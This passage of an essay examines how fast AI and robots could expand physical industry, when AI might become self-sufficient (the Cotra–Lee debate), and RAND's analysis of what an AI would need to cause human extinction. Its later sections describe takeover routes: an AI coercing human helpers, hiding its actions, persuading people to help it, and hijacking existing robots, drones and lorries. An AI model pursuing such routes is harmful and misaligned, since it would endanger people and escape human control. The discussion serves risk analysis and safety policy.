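Some work may resist automation. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. The earlier formula for research capacity gives the same 20-fold limit when machines do 95 per cent of the tasks and no task can substitute for another.

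The calculation assumes that nearly everyone can and will do the remaining work. If only a quarter of workers could retrain as electricians and move to where the factories are, the ceiling would be fivefold. The remaining jobs might also be unusually common in a fast-growing economy. Construction, for example, makes up four times as large a share of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy as it does today.

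Even so, fivefold growth would be enormous, and it would give engineers several years to automate the remaining work. Binder's argument is a good answer to economists who expect slow growth. It is much weaker evidence that machines could do without people, because if electricians do the twentieth task and all stop work, the 19 automated tasks soon stop too.

### From directed workers to self-copying robots

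Forethought predicts that an industrial explosion will begin with AI directing human workers, so the first stage wouldn't need robots. The workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. Forethought estimates that this could increase physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, better management would raise output about threefold, and twice as many people would do manual work. Those factors multiply to 12, and each is uncertain. The best-run companies may be ahead partly because they have better machines, which advice can't provide.

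In the next stage, robots build more robots. Forethought estimates an initial doubling time of about a year. This is close to Binder's estimate, but the two aren't fully independent because Binder helped suggest one of Forethought's methods. That method compares the annual output of American manufacturing with the value of its equipment and buildings. In 2022 output was about half that value, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten that. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

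Forethought then expects robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times. If robots cost half as much, the same factories can make twice as many, so growth speeds up. If the first three doublings take a year each and the growth rate doubles after every three, the next three take 18 months in total, the three after that take nine months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit within six years, which is impossible, so something must eventually limit growth.

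Forethought uses biology to estimate that limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it suggests that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. These animals show that something with a brain can reproduce this quickly, but not that anything so small could also build power stations. Forethought expects the fastest growth only after nanotechnology is developed, which has its own unsolved problems.

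### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra, whose "biological anchors" report supplied Karnofsky's figures, uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. They would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair whatever broke. The AI population would keep growing even if a plague killed every human.

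In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI systems, and Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

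Hands are one source of the gap. Lee thinks robot hands are far behind human ones, which are full of touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it. Cotra thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do, as she believes it did with self-driving cars. Binder gives some support to her view by noting that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so even a simple hand can do a lot if it is controlled well.

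Lee's argument about repair is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. Suppose a robot runs for 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes another robot 20 hours. A fifth of the fleet's work then goes on repairs, which leaves most of it for other tasks. If each repair took more than 100 hours, the fleet couldn't keep itself running. Lee reported on Starship's delivery robots six years before the debate, when they already worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects maintenance is part of the reason.

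Binder also thinks companies will have little reason to automate everything. A cheap robot bolted to the floor can do most of a job if a person brings it the parts, so he expects businesses to automate 95 to 99 per cent of the work and then expand with people doing the rest. This is plausible while workers are easy to find. But if industry grew as he predicts, workers would become scarce, and a machine that could do the last 1 per cent would be extremely valuable.

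*Tacit knowledge* is unwritten know-how, and the lack of it slowed the copying of atomic bombs. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this work by then, because more chips would be so profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trying them. Her first reply depends on people choosing to pass on what they know, though they have a strong commercial reason to do so.

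Part of the gap comes from different views of how soon AI could invent alternatives to robots, so two people could agree about every robot on the market and still give very different dates. Cotra doesn't rule out that superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research towards tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. Lee agrees that clever enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades.

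### A thousand people with earpieces

Cotra also asked about a weaker milestone, in which machines do most of the physical work and a thousand unskilled people do the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI's instructions. Lee thinks an AI could run a society through such workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, if the workers were willing. But he thinks the AI would need far more than a thousand, probably millions at least, because different people would have to be on site to deal with a broken machine at a mine in Chile and to climb telephone poles.

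Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to measure and track this number because it affects how an AI could take over. An AI that needed a few thousand helpers might coerce them or find enough volunteers. If it needed tens of millions, it would have to keep a large part of society working, and those workers could refuse. The number would fall with every job that robots took over, even if full self-sufficiency were still decades away.

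Lee and Cotra would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good the robots are. Production is still small, and few of these robots do useful work yet. Cotra puts production at thousands or tens of thousands a year, and the Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,000 in 2025. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about \$13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-sized Optimus for \$20,000.

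Binder reports that Epoch AI thinks factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly rose. Production was 10,000 in 2025, so it would have to double about every six or seven months. Output of more established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. If humanoid production doubled once a year, it would reach about 10 million in 2035, which fits Cotra's timetable better than Lee's, provided the robots are good enough for people to want them.

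### What an AI would need to cause extinction

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, examined whether an AI could kill everyone. According to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by the project's leader, Michael Vermeer, the team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat by looking for one involving nuclear war, disease or climate change. They considered whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

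They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, about 12,000, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team still considered extinction through engineered diseases plausible, though an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Industrial gases that warm the planet much more than carbon dioxide does could also cause extinction, but an AI would need to have hundreds of millions of tonnes made without anyone stopping it.

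According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four requirements. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and keep operating after society collapsed. The last requirement is similar to Cotra's self-sufficiency but easier to meet. An AI that only had to finish killing the survivors could run for a while on stored parts and existing power plants, even if it could not build new chip factories.

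Critics of the study object that an AI could take control of people first, make them run its power stations and build its robots, and not need to manage without them until much later. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. The critics' objection is a strong one against using the study as evidence that AI can't take over. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities. An AI would also need the means to make its threats credible.

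A superintelligence might not have to build the machines it needs. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of existing robots, including cars and drones, could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. Destruction also takes fewer machines than production. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because an attacker has to damage only one link to stop everything that depends on it. For example, an AI that controlled some delivery drones and lorries might be able to close a port, though it couldn't use them to make a microchip.

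Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for particular jobs and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is much less useful to a hijacker than a humanoid that can leave the building. Lee expects companies to prefer specialised robots anyway, because they are cheaper and easier to repair.
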